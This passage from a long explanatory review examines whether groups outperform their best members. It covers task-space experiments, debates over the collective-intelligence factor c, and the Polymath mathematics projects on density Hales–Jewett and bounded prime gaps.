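On the hardest question, which asked for the species, pairs with one antelope-trained member improved their accuracy more than people with general training who worked alone. Pairs in which both members had general training gained nothing from working together. People with antelope training did best when they worked alone. By the last third of the session, the accuracy of those working alone had improved by 41 per cent from their first attempts in training, compared with 24 per cent for pairs in which both members had antelope training. Pairs and individuals did not clearly differ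 in accuracy on the four easier questions.

Novices gained from working with a trained partner, but people who were already trained didn't gain from working with anyone. Straub and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for this, so a single result, such as the trained pairs' disadvantage, could be due to chance. The loss of speed is clearer, since people were faster alone whichever training they had received.

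Some of that loss comes from the study's design. One member of each pair entered the answers for both, and the two couldn't divide the photographs between them. The researchers also compared a pair's efficiency with the combined output of two people. If each person can correctly identify two animals per minute, a pair has to identify four to match that output. On the measure Almaatouq and colleagues used, the pair would only have to beat two. The two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether groups are more efficient, even if their groups work equally well.

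### Twenty tasks under the same conditions

Almaatouq and Duncan Watts, one of his co-authors in 2021, then worked on a much larger experiment led by Xinlan Emily Hu. The results appeared in *Management Science* in March 2026 as *The Task Space*.

The researchers collected 102 tasks from published studies of groups and described each by 24 features drawn from five older classifications. A panel of 121 online workers rated the tasks on 23 of the features, such as whether people would accept a correct answer once somebody explained it and whether a group could usefully divide the work. The researchers rated the tasks on the remaining feature themselves. They averaged the ratings to give each task a value between 0 and 1 on every feature, so a task could be partly creative and partly logical.

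They then chose 20 tasks that differed widely and made an easy, a medium and a hard version of each. Of the 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone and the rest worked in 134 groups of three or 106 groups of six. Each person or group did five tasks, with a practice round and then all three versions of each. This gave 120 group conditions (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with two group sizes) and 60 conditions in which people worked alone. The nominal groups came from those 60.

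On average, groups beat a random individual on 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93 per cent of the 120 conditions. They beat the best individual on only five tasks and in 26 per cent of the conditions. The groups' performance ranged from about a third of the best individual's to 60 per cent above it.

| Result for groups | Examples |
|---|---|
| Better than the best individual | Word Construction, Recall Association |
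| Better than a random individual, but not the best | Typing, Room Assignment |
| Little or no advantage | Whac-a-Mole, Random Dot Motion |

Studying only one of these tasks could have led an experimenter to almost any conclusion about groups. Random Dot Motion tests what people can see, as did the striped patches that Bahrami's pairs looked at. Bahrami's pairs did better than the better partner alone, but groups of three and six gained little or nothing from working together on Random Dot Motion.

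Difficulty didn't have a consistent effect either. As the room assignments became harder, groups did better relative to a random individual, but as Whac-a-Mole became harder, they did worse relative to both a random individual and the best one. The 2021 finding that groups do relatively better on harder problems therefore holds for room assignment but isn't a general rule.

### What predicted a group advantage

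The results varied almost as much within types of task as across all the tasks, so sorting tasks by type, the usual way to explain such differences, explains little here. The types come from an influential classification by McGrath (1984), which distinguishes, among others, tasks that ask for ideas from tasks that have a correct answer. Word Construction and Advertisement Writing, for instance, both ask people to generate something, but groups beat the best individual only at Word Construction.

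*The Task Space* instead used the 24 features, along with difficulty and group size, to predict how well groups would do, with a regression that shrinks the influence of features that add little. To measure how much each feature mattered, the researchers shuffled its values among the tasks and checked how much worse the predictions became.

Whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer mattered most to the predictions. Shuffling the values of this feature worsened predictions of strong advantage by about 20 per cent and of weak advantage by about 15 per cent. Laughlin had proposed this condition to explain why one correct member can convince a group. Creative content came second, worsening both predictions by just over 10 per cent when shuffled, and it also favoured groups. Groups also did better when they could divide the work into separate parts, but this feature had a much smaller effect.

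Groups did worse when it was harder to tell whether a solution was right. They did well at Unscramble Words, where the answer is obvious once somebody sees it, and badly at Moral Reasoning, where people can go on disagreeing. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals*, Hu says that bringing different perspectives together is very inefficient and can lead to conflict, although people often expect it to make groups best at ambiguous problems.

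The two generation tasks, constructing words and writing advertisements, illustrate both effects. They are similarly creative, but anyone can check whether a string of letters is an English word, while even professionals find it hard to predict which headline readers will click on. The researchers think that groups writing advertisements got caught up in discussing whether each one was appealing, while groups constructing words just added them to the list.

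Luck may explain part of this pattern. When nobody can say for certain how good an advertisement is, its score depends more on chance, which inflates the best individual's score and makes a group look worse in comparison. But when answers were uncertain, groups also did less well relative to a random individual, who is as likely to be unlucky as lucky. Luck can't explain that result, so uncertain answers probably do make groups less effective.

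The experiment doesn't show which features cause the advantage, because the researchers varied whole tasks rather than individual features. Word Construction differs from Advertisement Writing in many ways besides how easily people can check the answers. A more direct test would give all groups the same task but let only some groups check their answers, for example by showing them which of their words were in the dictionary.

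A 2022 review by Graf-Drasch and others, which *The Task Space* cites in support, reached a similar conclusion from 21 earlier studies. They found that groups showed collective intelligence only on "well-structured" tasks, which have a sure procedure for reaching a solution and either verifiable answers or several options to choose from. The support is indirect because collective intelligence in that review means that groups that do well on one task also do well on others. Groups could be consistent in this way without any of them beating its best member.

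### Five tasks the model had not seen

With 24 features and only 15 tasks, a model can easily explain results it has already seen, so the researchers kept the last five tasks out of the model and tested whether it could predict their results. They measured its typical error on a scale where 1 means the group and the individual did equally well and 1.6 means the group did 60 per cent better.

| Information used to make the prediction | Typical error, compared with the best individual | Typical error, compared with a random individual |
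|---|---|---|
| McGrath's types | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Features based on McGrath's types, as matters of degree | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| All 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Predictions based on McGrath's types were no better than predicting the average of the first 15 tasks every time. Predictions using all the features had about 43 per cent less squared error than those using his types, in both comparisons. So results on some tasks did help predict results on others.

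The model would be a rough guide for anyone deciding whether to form a group. Its typical error is 0.28, so if it predicts that a group will beat the best individual by 10 per cent, the group could easily do 15 per cent worse or 35 per cent better than that individual. The model is more useful for telling tasks that suit groups very well from those that suit them very badly.

Five tasks are also a small sample for testing the model. Each task had six conditions, but these share almost all their features, so the 30 conditions don't amount to 30 separate tests. The significance tests estimate how much the results would vary within these five tasks, not how well the model would do on others.

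### More ideas than one person, fewer than several

Groups' good results on creative tasks seem to contradict the brainstorming experiments, in which groups lost many ideas because members had to wait to speak. In one of the 20 tasks, Putting Food Into Categories, participants thought of ways to categorize food items. Groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in a nominal group.

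The results differ because the brainstorming researchers compared groups with the combined output of people working alone (a nominal group), while *The Task Space* compares them with one person. Suppose three people working alone think of 10, 8 and 6 ideas, and 4 of the 24 are duplicates. A group of three that thinks of 16 ideas beats the best individual by 60 per cent but falls 20 per cent short of the 20 different ideas the three people had separately.

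The same is true of Diehl and Stroebe's experiment with the lights. The groups that sat around a table produced up to about twice as many ideas as an average individual, but only about half as many as four individuals combined.

The researchers say that a group would need a ratio equal to its number of members to do better than separate work. That standard is too strict, because it assumes that everyone does as well as the best individual and that no two people have the same idea. In the example with 20 different ideas, a group of three would need a ratio of only 2 to match separate work. But a ratio of 1.6 still gives little reason to bring people together if someone could collect their lists instead.

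Pooling could also explain much of the groups' success on the word tasks. Suppose three people each have an even chance of unscrambling any one of 20 words. They average 10, and the best of the three gets about 12. If they write down every answer that any of them finds, they will have 17.5 words on average, 47 per cent more than the best individual. Six such people would have 19.7, 53 per cent more than the best of the six.

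Those leads are close to the largest that the researchers found on any task. Yet every word in the calculation is one that at least one member could get alone. Anna, Ben and Carla beat their best member in the same way. Working together may also have helped people find words they would have missed alone, for instance if one person's wrong guess suggested the right word to another. To detect that effect, the researchers would have to compare groups with the pooled answers of people working alone, as the truth-wins baseline does.

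### Did the room-assignment results change?

In a 2021 experiment, groups beat the most efficient individual at the hardest room assignments. In a 2026 experiment, groups beat a random individual at Room Assignment but not the best one. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Three | Three or six |
| Measure | Score, time, and score per minute | Final score |
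| Best individual | Best record on earlier problems | Best result on the same problem |

Groups' strong advantage in 2021 was in score per minute. On score alone, they beat a random individual but fell slightly short of the highest scorer, as they did in 2026. They fell short in 2021 even though the best individual was picked in advance, which made the standard easier to beat than in 2026.

In a third experiment, reported in *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave 85 people, mostly students, room-assignment problems to solve alone or in groups of three over video. On easy problems, groups scored 100 per cent of the maximum and individuals 94. On harder ones, groups scored 90 and individuals 94, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. At first sight, collaboration helped with easy problems and harmed with hard ones, the reverse of the pattern in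 the two earlier experiments.

This is weak evidence of a reversal. The 21 people who worked in groups on each kind of problem made up seven groups, but the analysis counted them as 21 results. Each group gave one joint answer, so the tests must understate the uncertainty. The harder problems had eight students, six rooms and eight constraints, far smaller than the hardest problems of 2021, which had 18 students and 18 constraints. Nederhand and colleagues didn't record how long people took, so they couldn't test whether groups were more efficient in the earlier sense.

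The way people worked may matter too. In the video groups, one member shared a screen for the others, so the three couldn't all move students at once as the 2021 groups could. Nederhand and colleagues suspect that some members left the work to that person, although they didn't measure this. If so, part of the 2021 groups' speed came from letting all three members move students.

### Strangers with a few minutes

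The 20 tasks were short and self-contained, and people did them online with little or no training. Members of a permanent team know who is good at what, which should help them weigh one another's opinions, and they have had time to settle how they work together. Michaelsen's classroom teams had these advantages, but nobody has repeated the 20-task comparison with teams like them. *The Task Space* cautions that extending the method to tasks in organisations will not be trivial, because those tasks often require special skills and form part of longer projects.

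The figure of five in 20 is not an estimate of how often groups beat the best individual at work in general. The researchers took the tasks from a collection they describe as not representative, picking some by hand and others at random. A collection with more word puzzles and fewer games like Whac-a-Mole would have given a higher figure.

The researchers also compared the groups with other people from the same pool, not with their own members. If a group of six unscrambles a word that six other people all missed, one of its members might still have been able to solve it alone. Unlike Trouche and colleagues in Neuchâtel, the researchers didn't test the members alone first, so they couldn't rule this out.

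## Do collective-intelligence scores show that groups exceed their members?

The 20-task experiment compared groups with individuals, one task at a time. Other researchers have compared groups with one another to find out whether a group that is good at one task tends to be good at the rest. They call this general ability *collective intelligence*. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review, describes two lines of research that share the name. One studies *synergy*, in which a team outperforms what its members could do separately. The other studies a statistical factor called *c*, which is meant to capture how well a group does across many different tasks. Researchers calculate the two from different numbers, so a high c does not by itself show synergy.

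### One factor from many scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later psychologists found the same pattern in tests of reasoning, vocabulary and memory. They summarise it with *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could account for many observed ones. On intelligence tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation between people, and the second accounts for much less. Psychologists call the first factor general intelligence, or *g*.

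The same method works for groups if each group counts as one test-taker. The correlations below come from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), which introduced c. In that study, forty groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles called matrices, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together.

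| | Brainstorming | Matrix puzzles | Moral reasoning | Shopping trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.30 | | | |
| Moral reasoning | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
| Shopping trip | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. All ten correlations are positive, but their average is a weak 0.28. At that level, one score accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other.

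In its simplest form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Put all the tasks on the same scale by subtracting the average group's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Each task now has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the five together have a variance of 5.
2. Find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most between groups, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The tasks that correlate most with the others get the largest weights.
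3. Divide the variance of that sum by 5. Here it is 2.16, so the first factor accounts for 43 per cent of the total.
4. Use the weights to calculate one score for each group, which is its c.

If all the correlations between *n* tasks had the same value *r*, the first factor's share would be

[1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]/*n*

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, this gives 42 per cent. Five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent, and a correlation of just 0.125 would give 30 per cent. So with few tasks, a first factor in the range typical of intelligence tests isn't impressive by itself. The second factor's share is more informative, because it was only 18 per cent, less than half that of the first.

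### The 2010 experiments

In the first of their two studies, Woolley and colleagues brought together 40 groups of three people for up to five hours. After the tasks in the table, each group played checkers against a computer. The groups' c scores had a correlation of 0.52 with how well they played. The members had also taken an intelligence test individually, but the correlations of their average score (0.18) and the highest member's score (0.13) with how well the group played were not statistically significant.

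The second study had 152 groups of two to five people. One factor again explained the most variation, 44 per cent against 20 per cent for the next. The final task was to design a house, garage and pool with limited materials and strict building rules. *g versus c*, a review of research on c (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), gives the correlation between c and groups' scores on this task as 0.28. The correlation between members' average intelligence and those scores was 0.18, the same as in the first study.

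With both studies combined, c correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups with more intelligent members therefore tended to score slightly higher on c.

The first study had only 40 groups, so the contrast is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval is 0.25 to 0.72 for the correlation between c and checkers, and −0.14 to 0.47 for the correlation between average intelligence and checkers. In the second study, the correlations of c and average intelligence with the final task were much closer together.

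Woolley and colleagues also found three features of groups that predicted a high c. How united, motivated or satisfied the group felt did not predict it.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average score on a test of reading emotions | 0.26 |
| Unequal numbers of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |

The emotion test, called *Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, has 36 photographs of the area around people's eyes. For each, the test-taker picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Woolley and colleagues used it to measure *social sensitivity*. Women scored higher on it than men, which seemed to explain most of the link between c and the proportion of women in a group. Some groups wore electronic badges that recorded who spoke when. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores.

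Social sensitivity may help even when people can't see one another. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, the eyes test predicted c equally well in face-to-face and online groups, so the test may measure a wider ability to understand other people. But these are correlations, and none of the studies raised a group's social sensitivity or evened out its speaking turns to see whether c went up.

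### Does a single factor fit?

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from four studies, totalling 487 groups. They concluded that the data didn't support a general factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Some of the correlations between tasks were low or negative. They used simulations to argue that much of what group scores have in common could come from differences between individual members.

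The loadings in the first 2010 study illustrate the problem with calling the factor general. A *loading* is the correlation between a task and the factor, and its square is the share of the task's variation that the factor explains. Rowe and colleagues list loadings of 0.73 for matrix puzzles and 0.69 for typing, but only 0.36 for moral reasoning and 0.32 for brainstorming. So c explained about half of the variation in the first two tasks and 10 to 13 per cent in the other two. The average across all five tasks was 31 per cent, which is lower than the 43 per cent given earlier because it excludes variation specific to a single task.

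Some statisticians recommend that a single factor explain, on average, at least 50 per cent of the variation in scores on each task, and none of the samples that Rowe and colleagues examined reached that standard. But it would also rule out some respectable tests of individual intelligence. When 85 students took a four-part intelligence test, a single factor fitted the results very well but explained an average of only 30 per cent of the variation. Across 12 samples of groups, 163 of 171 correlations between tasks were positive, although most were below 0.30. Groups therefore seem to differ in something that affects many tasks, but it leaves most of the variation on each task unexplained.

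More worryingly, the result depends on who does the research. Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples, 12 of them from Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt involving Woolley's team reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. That could reflect bias, but the independent teams also used different tasks. Barlow and Dennis, for example, gave groups only three tasks and a more complex fourth one, and just half of the correlations were positive. With so few tasks, one unsuitable task can hide a common factor.

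### Clever groups or clever members?

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that a common factor, c, exists but argued that it is just the members' own intelligence measured in a group. They ran three studies in Britain and India, with 106 groups of two to four people. When they combined the second and third studies, members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores. They considered this relationship statistically indistinguishable from a perfect one.

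A correlation of 0.15, like the one Woolley and colleagues found, corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variance. Bates and Gupta's figure may be higher partly because they used a type of model that usually allows for measurement error, which raises such figures. Their group tasks were also more like the puzzles in an ordinary intelligence test. Rowe and colleagues point out that most studies of c give members one kind of test and groups quite different ones, which makes individual intelligence look less important than it is.

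A later independent test supports that explanation. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, studied 85 Australian university students in 29 groups. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.24 with the group's total score on five tasks, but at 0.69 with its score on matrix puzzles, which resembled part of the individual test. Yet in the first 2010 study, members also took a matrix test, and their average score correlated at just 0.19 with the group's score on matrix puzzles. Different tests can't explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.19, but chance might, because the samples were only 29 and 40 groups.

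In the Australian groups, a two-factor model fitted the results better than a one-factor model. The first factor covered brainstorming, matrix puzzles and memory, and the second covered vocabulary. Neither model fitted well by the usual standards. The groups' total scores correlated at only 0.11 with their results on an exercise about surviving on the Moon.

Rowe and colleagues conclude that social sensitivity and turn-taking had little or no relationship with collective intelligence. Groups with less equal turns did slightly better, the opposite of Woolley's result. However, the correlation between social sensitivity and the total score was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.26 Woolley found in 2010. It wasn't statistically significant because the study had only 29 groups, and a study that size would miss a correlation of 0.27 nearly three times out of four.

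### What the pooled data add

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to Credé and Howardson in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) then published a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between groups' scores on different tasks was 0.27, almost the same as in the first study, in 2010, and the common factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. With this many groups, luck can't explain the pattern. But all 22 studies came from the same research team, and about half were unpublished. Rowe and colleagues criticise the analysis for leaving out other teams' studies, most of which reached different conclusions.

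The way a group worked together was the strongest predictor of c, ahead of members' skill and the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, describes process as about twice as important as individual skill. This is a claim about differences between groups. If researchers put people in groups of three at random, the variance in the groups' average ability is only a third of the variance among individuals. Skill then explains less of the difference between groups' scores, even if every group depends on it heavily. A short test also measures skill imperfectly, which makes skill look even less important.

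It isn't clear that c predicts a group's results any better than an ordinary intelligence test for its members does. In the review by Rowe and colleagues, c had an average correlation of 0.26 with results on later tasks, across 857 groups. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 in the few studies of c that measured both. But in three earlier meta-analyses of group performance, which covered many more kinds of team, the correlation for average intelligence was 0.28.

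Woolley's team has since revised its account of the factor. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley reanalysed the 22 studies and found that a model with three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fitted better than the alternatives. It fitted best in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. This suggests that a single score misses differences in what groups are good at. Because the reanalysis used the same data, it doesn't meet the call for independent replications.

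### A ranking without a benchmark

Even if all the objections fail and c is a real and stable property of groups, it doesn't show that any group exceeds its members. The calculation first subtracts the average group's score, so a group's c depends only on how it compares with other groups. In the first 2010 study, c ranged from −2.67 to 1.56 and averaged exactly zero, as the method guarantees. The top group did much better than most of the others, but its members might have done even better alone.

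Three imaginary teams show how this can happen.

| Team | Puzzles: team | Puzzles: best member | Typing: team | Typing: best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 14 | 16 | 70 | 75 |
| Blue | 11 | 15 | 60 | 72 |
| Green | 8 | 13 | 50 | 68 |

The Red team is best at both tasks and the Green team worst, so Red has the highest c and Green the lowest. Yet every team does worse than its best member at both tasks. If every team scored 10 more points for puzzles and 30 more for typing, all three would beat their best member at both, but the correlation between the tasks and each team's c would not change. So we can't tell from a team's c whether it does better than its best member.

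Bates and Gupta's result also doesn't settle whether groups exceed their members. If every group scored exactly five points below its average member, members' ability would still explain all of the differences between groups.

If groups wasted their best member's ability, c would hardly depend on it, so the weak correlation between the two doesn't show that groups add something of their own. A group's score would rise and fall with its best member's ability if it adopted that person's answers, but much less if it followed whoever talked most. The link between c and turn-taking fits this explanation, because members who hardly speak can't contribute what they know. A high c might then mean that a group wastes less of its members' ability than other groups do, without achieving more than its best member could alone.

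### Groups and members on the same tasks

To find out, researchers would need to have people do the same tasks alone and score them on the same scale. They could then check whether the groups with the highest c also show a strong group advantage.

The 2010 article doesn't include this comparison, although Woolley and colleagues had some of the data for it. In the second study, 63 people did the architectural task alone. Their intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33, but the article doesn't report whether the groups' designs were better than theirs. The main findings of Riedl and colleagues are about whether c exists, what predicts it and what it predicts. None of these findings requires testing people alone on the group's tasks.

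The 20-task experiment did compare groups with individuals, though not to test c. Its groups failed to beat the best individual at typing, and they did badly at moral reasoning. Both kinds of task were among the five that produced the first c scores.

One study of c came closer to answering this question. In work by Woolley and Aggarwal, listed by Rowe and colleagues, 59 student teams, mostly of four or five people, took four exams over six weeks. The teams' rate of improvement, after allowing for their members' individual improvement, had a correlation of 0.29 with c. So teams with a high c may learn to use their members better over time. But a team can improve quickly and still be behind its best member, and the correlation doesn't show how many teams overtook theirs.

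Meslec, Aggarwal and Curseu (2016) make the clearest comparison between groups and their members in *The Insensitive Ruins It All*. They gave the eyes test to 154 students at a Dutch university, first individually and then in 30 groups. The groups also did a set of tasks that measured c.

| | Average score out of 36 | Correlation with c |
|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive member | 19.5 | 0.52 |
| Average member | 22.8 | 0.48 |
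| Most sensitive member | 25.3 | 0.41 |
| Group together | 29.3 | 0.38 |

Meslec and colleagues were mainly interested in the first row, and they conclude that sensitive members can't make up for an insensitive one. But with only 30 groups, the four correlations are too close to rank with confidence.

On average, the groups scored four points higher than their best member, though they were taking the test for the second time. Pooling answers could produce a lead that large without any discussion. If five people voted on each photograph, and each was right 63 per cent of the time, as the average student was, they would score about 30.6 on the same assumptions as in the calculation for the classroom teams. That is more than the real groups scored. Real photographs vary in difficulty, so an actual vote would gain less.

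Kosinski and others have shown that voting can raise scores on an intelligence test. As Rowe and colleagues describe the experiment, people took a matrix test alone and scored an average IQ of 122. The researchers then combined the answers of 12 people at a time, without any discussion among them, by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined answers scored 145.

The eyes test is also limited as a measure of what groups can do, because it covers only one skill, and that skill isn't c. Even so, the students' answer sheets could have provided some of the missing evidence by showing how often a group chose the right word for a photograph that every member had misread alone. But Meslec and colleagues analysed only the total scores.

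## Did the Polymath projects prove what no participant could have proved alone?

Psychologists usually give groups a few minutes or hours to work on problems that somebody has already solved. Research mathematicians work on unsolved problems, sometimes for years, and other experts can check their proofs line by line. Mathematics is therefore a good place to look for discoveries that people made together and none of them could have made alone. Since 2009, mathematicians have run a series of *Polymath projects*, in which anyone can help solve a research problem by posting comments on a blog.

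### Gowers's proposal

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, proposed the idea on his blog in January 2009. Large mathematical collaborations already existed. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes two of Gowers's examples, the classification of finite simple groups and the search for large prime numbers on thousands of idle computers. But both tasks split easily into parts, and Gowers wanted to know whether a large group could also solve a problem that doesn't split easily.

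He had three reasons for hoping so. The first was that solving a problem sometimes takes a lucky idea, and the more people think about the problem, the more likely it is that one of them will have that idea. If each of 20 mathematicians has a 5 per cent chance, the truth-wins formula gives the group a 64 per cent chance. The second was that people know different things. The third was that they are good at different parts of research. Some produce ideas, some find the flaws in them, and others work out the details or explain an idea more clearly.

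Luck alone would only raise a group to the truth-wins baseline, which 20 people working separately could also reach. Differences in knowledge and skill could take the group further, because one person's idea may need another person's technique. In Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers adds that a group can save time, because a mathematician may spend months on an approach that another expert would have immediately recognized as hopeless.

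To get these benefits, people had to share unfinished work. Gowers drew up twelve rules, which he later expanded to fifteen. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes two of them. One allowed thoughts to be tentative, incomplete or even wrong, and the other described the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress". Gowers also asked people not to go away and do calculations on paper, although participants didn't follow this strictly, according to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*. Nobody has to wait their turn on a blog, so the format avoids the blocking that Diehl and Stroebe found in brainstorming groups.

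### A new proof of a known theorem

For the first project, Polymath1, Gowers chose the *density Hales–Jewett theorem*, which is about tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. On the ordinary board, you can put crosses in six of the nine squares without making a line of three, for example by leaving one diagonal empty. Filling the same share of the cells without making a line gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. The theorem implies that on a board with enough dimensions, anyone who fills one cell in a thousand must make a line, whichever cells they choose.

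Each cell of an *n*-dimensional board with *k* cells along each side has a label of *n* numbers from 1 to *k*. In a *combinatorial line*, one or more of the numbers run from 1 to *k* together while the rest stay fixed. On a three-dimensional board with *k* = 3, fixing the first number at 2 gives the line (2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (2, 3, 3). According to the theorem, for every *k* and every fraction δ greater than zero, if *n* is large enough, every set containing at least a fraction δ of the cells includes a combinatorial line.

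Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from *ergodic theory*, which studies how systems behave over the long run. Their proof didn't show how many dimensions are enough. Gowers asked for a proof that used only combinatorics, starting with just *k* = 3 and using an approach he suggested. He would also have counted it as a success if the project explained why the approach failed. Even so, he thought the chances of success were "substantially less than 100%".

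The project began on 1 February, and on 10 March Gowers announced that the group had probably solved the problem. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who hosted the project's wiki, reviewed the work after seven weeks in *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009). He reported that there had been more than 1,000 mathematical comments and that the project's own timeline listed notable contributions from 23 people. By then the group appeared to have a proof for every *k*, using a different approach from the one Gowers had suggested.

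The participants published their result under a joint pseudonym, D.H.J. Polymath. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) gives the first elementary proof and the first estimate of how many dimensions are enough. For *k* = 3, the estimate is a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows in proportion to 1/δ². A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has almost 20,000 digits. For larger *k*, the estimates grow even faster. *HJ numbers revisited* (2026) calls the group's proof a landmark and gives a bound that grows far more slowly.

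The group had therefore found a kind of proof that nobody had published in the 18 years since the first proof. But two people had already proved the theorem itself, and others were soon able to use the group's ideas. As with the students in Neuchâtel, using a solution was easier than finding one. Before the group had finished writing up its proof, the mathematician Tim Austin released another, and said that Polymath1 had been crucial to his work. *A simple proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem* (2012) follows the group's strategy but is significantly simpler.

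### From 70 million to 246

Prime numbers become rarer as they get larger, but mathematicians believe that pairs only 2 apart, such as 41 and 43, never run out. In May 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. Zhang noted that the number could be lowered and left that to others.

Improvements began within weeks, as ten participants and observers recall in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014). After different people made three small improvements, others began to post more under a blog post by Scott Morrison. In June they agreed to turn the discussion into Polymath8.

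Zhang's argument uses a pattern of *k* whole numbers, such as (0, 2, 6), which you can shift along the number line to get (5, 7, 11) or (11, 13, 17). He proved that when *k* is large enough, infinitely many shifted copies of a suitable pattern contain at least two primes. Those primes are at most the width of the pattern apart, so this width is the bound. A pattern such as (0, 2, 4) isn't suitable because every shifted copy contains a multiple of 3. Zhang needed *k* = 3,500,000 and used a pattern about 70 million wide. To lower the bound, the group could find narrower patterns or make the argument work for a smaller *k*.

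| Bound on the gap | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 63,374,611 | Mark Lewko's change to one crude estimate |
| 59,874,594 | A short paper by Tim Trudgian |
| 59,470,640 | Morrison's blog post |
| 48,112,378 | The group's first reduction in *k* |
| About 280,000 | The group's corrections to a paper by János Pintz |
| 4,680 | The group's final version of Zhang's argument |
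| 600 | Maynard's new method |
| 246 | Maynard and the group together |

Five teams split the work. One looked for narrow patterns, and another improved the *sieve*, the technique that turns facts about the distribution of primes into a value of *k*. The other three worked on those facts. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who led the project, compares the work to a factory production line, because each team could immediately use another's improvements. The bound fell almost daily for several weeks.

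This let people contribute without mastering the whole proof. Andrew Sutherland, a research scientist at MIT, was not an expert in this kind of number theory, but finding narrow patterns was a self-contained problem that suited his skills. Wouter Castryck, who worked on the same part, admits he did not understand every detail of the rest. The first full draft was 163 pages long, and Tao writes that nobody had to learn all of it during the research.

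Polymath8 therefore resembled factored cognition, although the contributors were skilled mathematicians who could all read the whole discussion. Somebody also had to make sure the parts fitted together. Emmanuel Kowalski, a professor at ETH Zurich, checked the draft line by line and recalculated every constant. He found only one minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. But he thinks a similarly long paper could have serious errors if its authors worked more loosely, without strong guidance like Tao's.

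In October 2013, while the group was proofreading, James Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he quickly lowered to 600. Maynard, a young mathematician at Oxford, had read some of the group's posts but had avoided working on anything too close to its project. He had returned to his own idea from several months earlier about modifying the sieve, and found a way round the obstacle that had stopped him. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls the new proof much simpler than Zhang's. It didn't need the new facts about the distribution of primes, which had been the hardest part of Zhang's work and the group's.

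The group had cut Morrison's bound by a factor of about 12,700, and Maynard cut the group's by a factor of less than 8, but the size of a reduction is a poor measure of how hard it was to find. The group was very good at improving Zhang's method, but two people thinking separately found the better method. A single case can't show that groups are bad at finding new methods, and the group in Polymath1 had found one.

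Maynard then joined the group for a second phase. With faster computer calculations, they soon lowered the bound from 600 to 300, and eventually to 246. Maynard had also reached a bound of 12 by assuming an unproved conjecture about the distribution of primes. To improve on that, the group had to raise one measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. They got it to 1.845, then 1.937, then 1.951, and after several weeks they found a trick that raised it to 2.018 and lowered the bound to 8. Further work, assuming a stronger version of the conjecture, lowered the bound to 6, the lowest that sieve methods alone can reach.

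Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, says he saved the group from a dead end during this phase. He woke up one morning and realised that something they were trying to construct would contradict a known limit on sieves. The experts then worked out the mathematics of his objection. Gowers had expected this sort of help, which people can give without being able to solve the whole problem.

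### Half a solution to the Erdős problem

Polymath5 took up a problem that Paul Erdős posed in the 1930s and later offered $500 to solve. The problem is whether an endless sequence of +1s and −1s can be arranged so that, if you move along it in steps of any fixed size and add up the terms you land on, the running total always stays within one fixed limit. If the sequence alternates +1, −1, +1, −1, the totals for steps of one are always 1 or 0. But steps of two land on −1 every time, so the total falls for ever.

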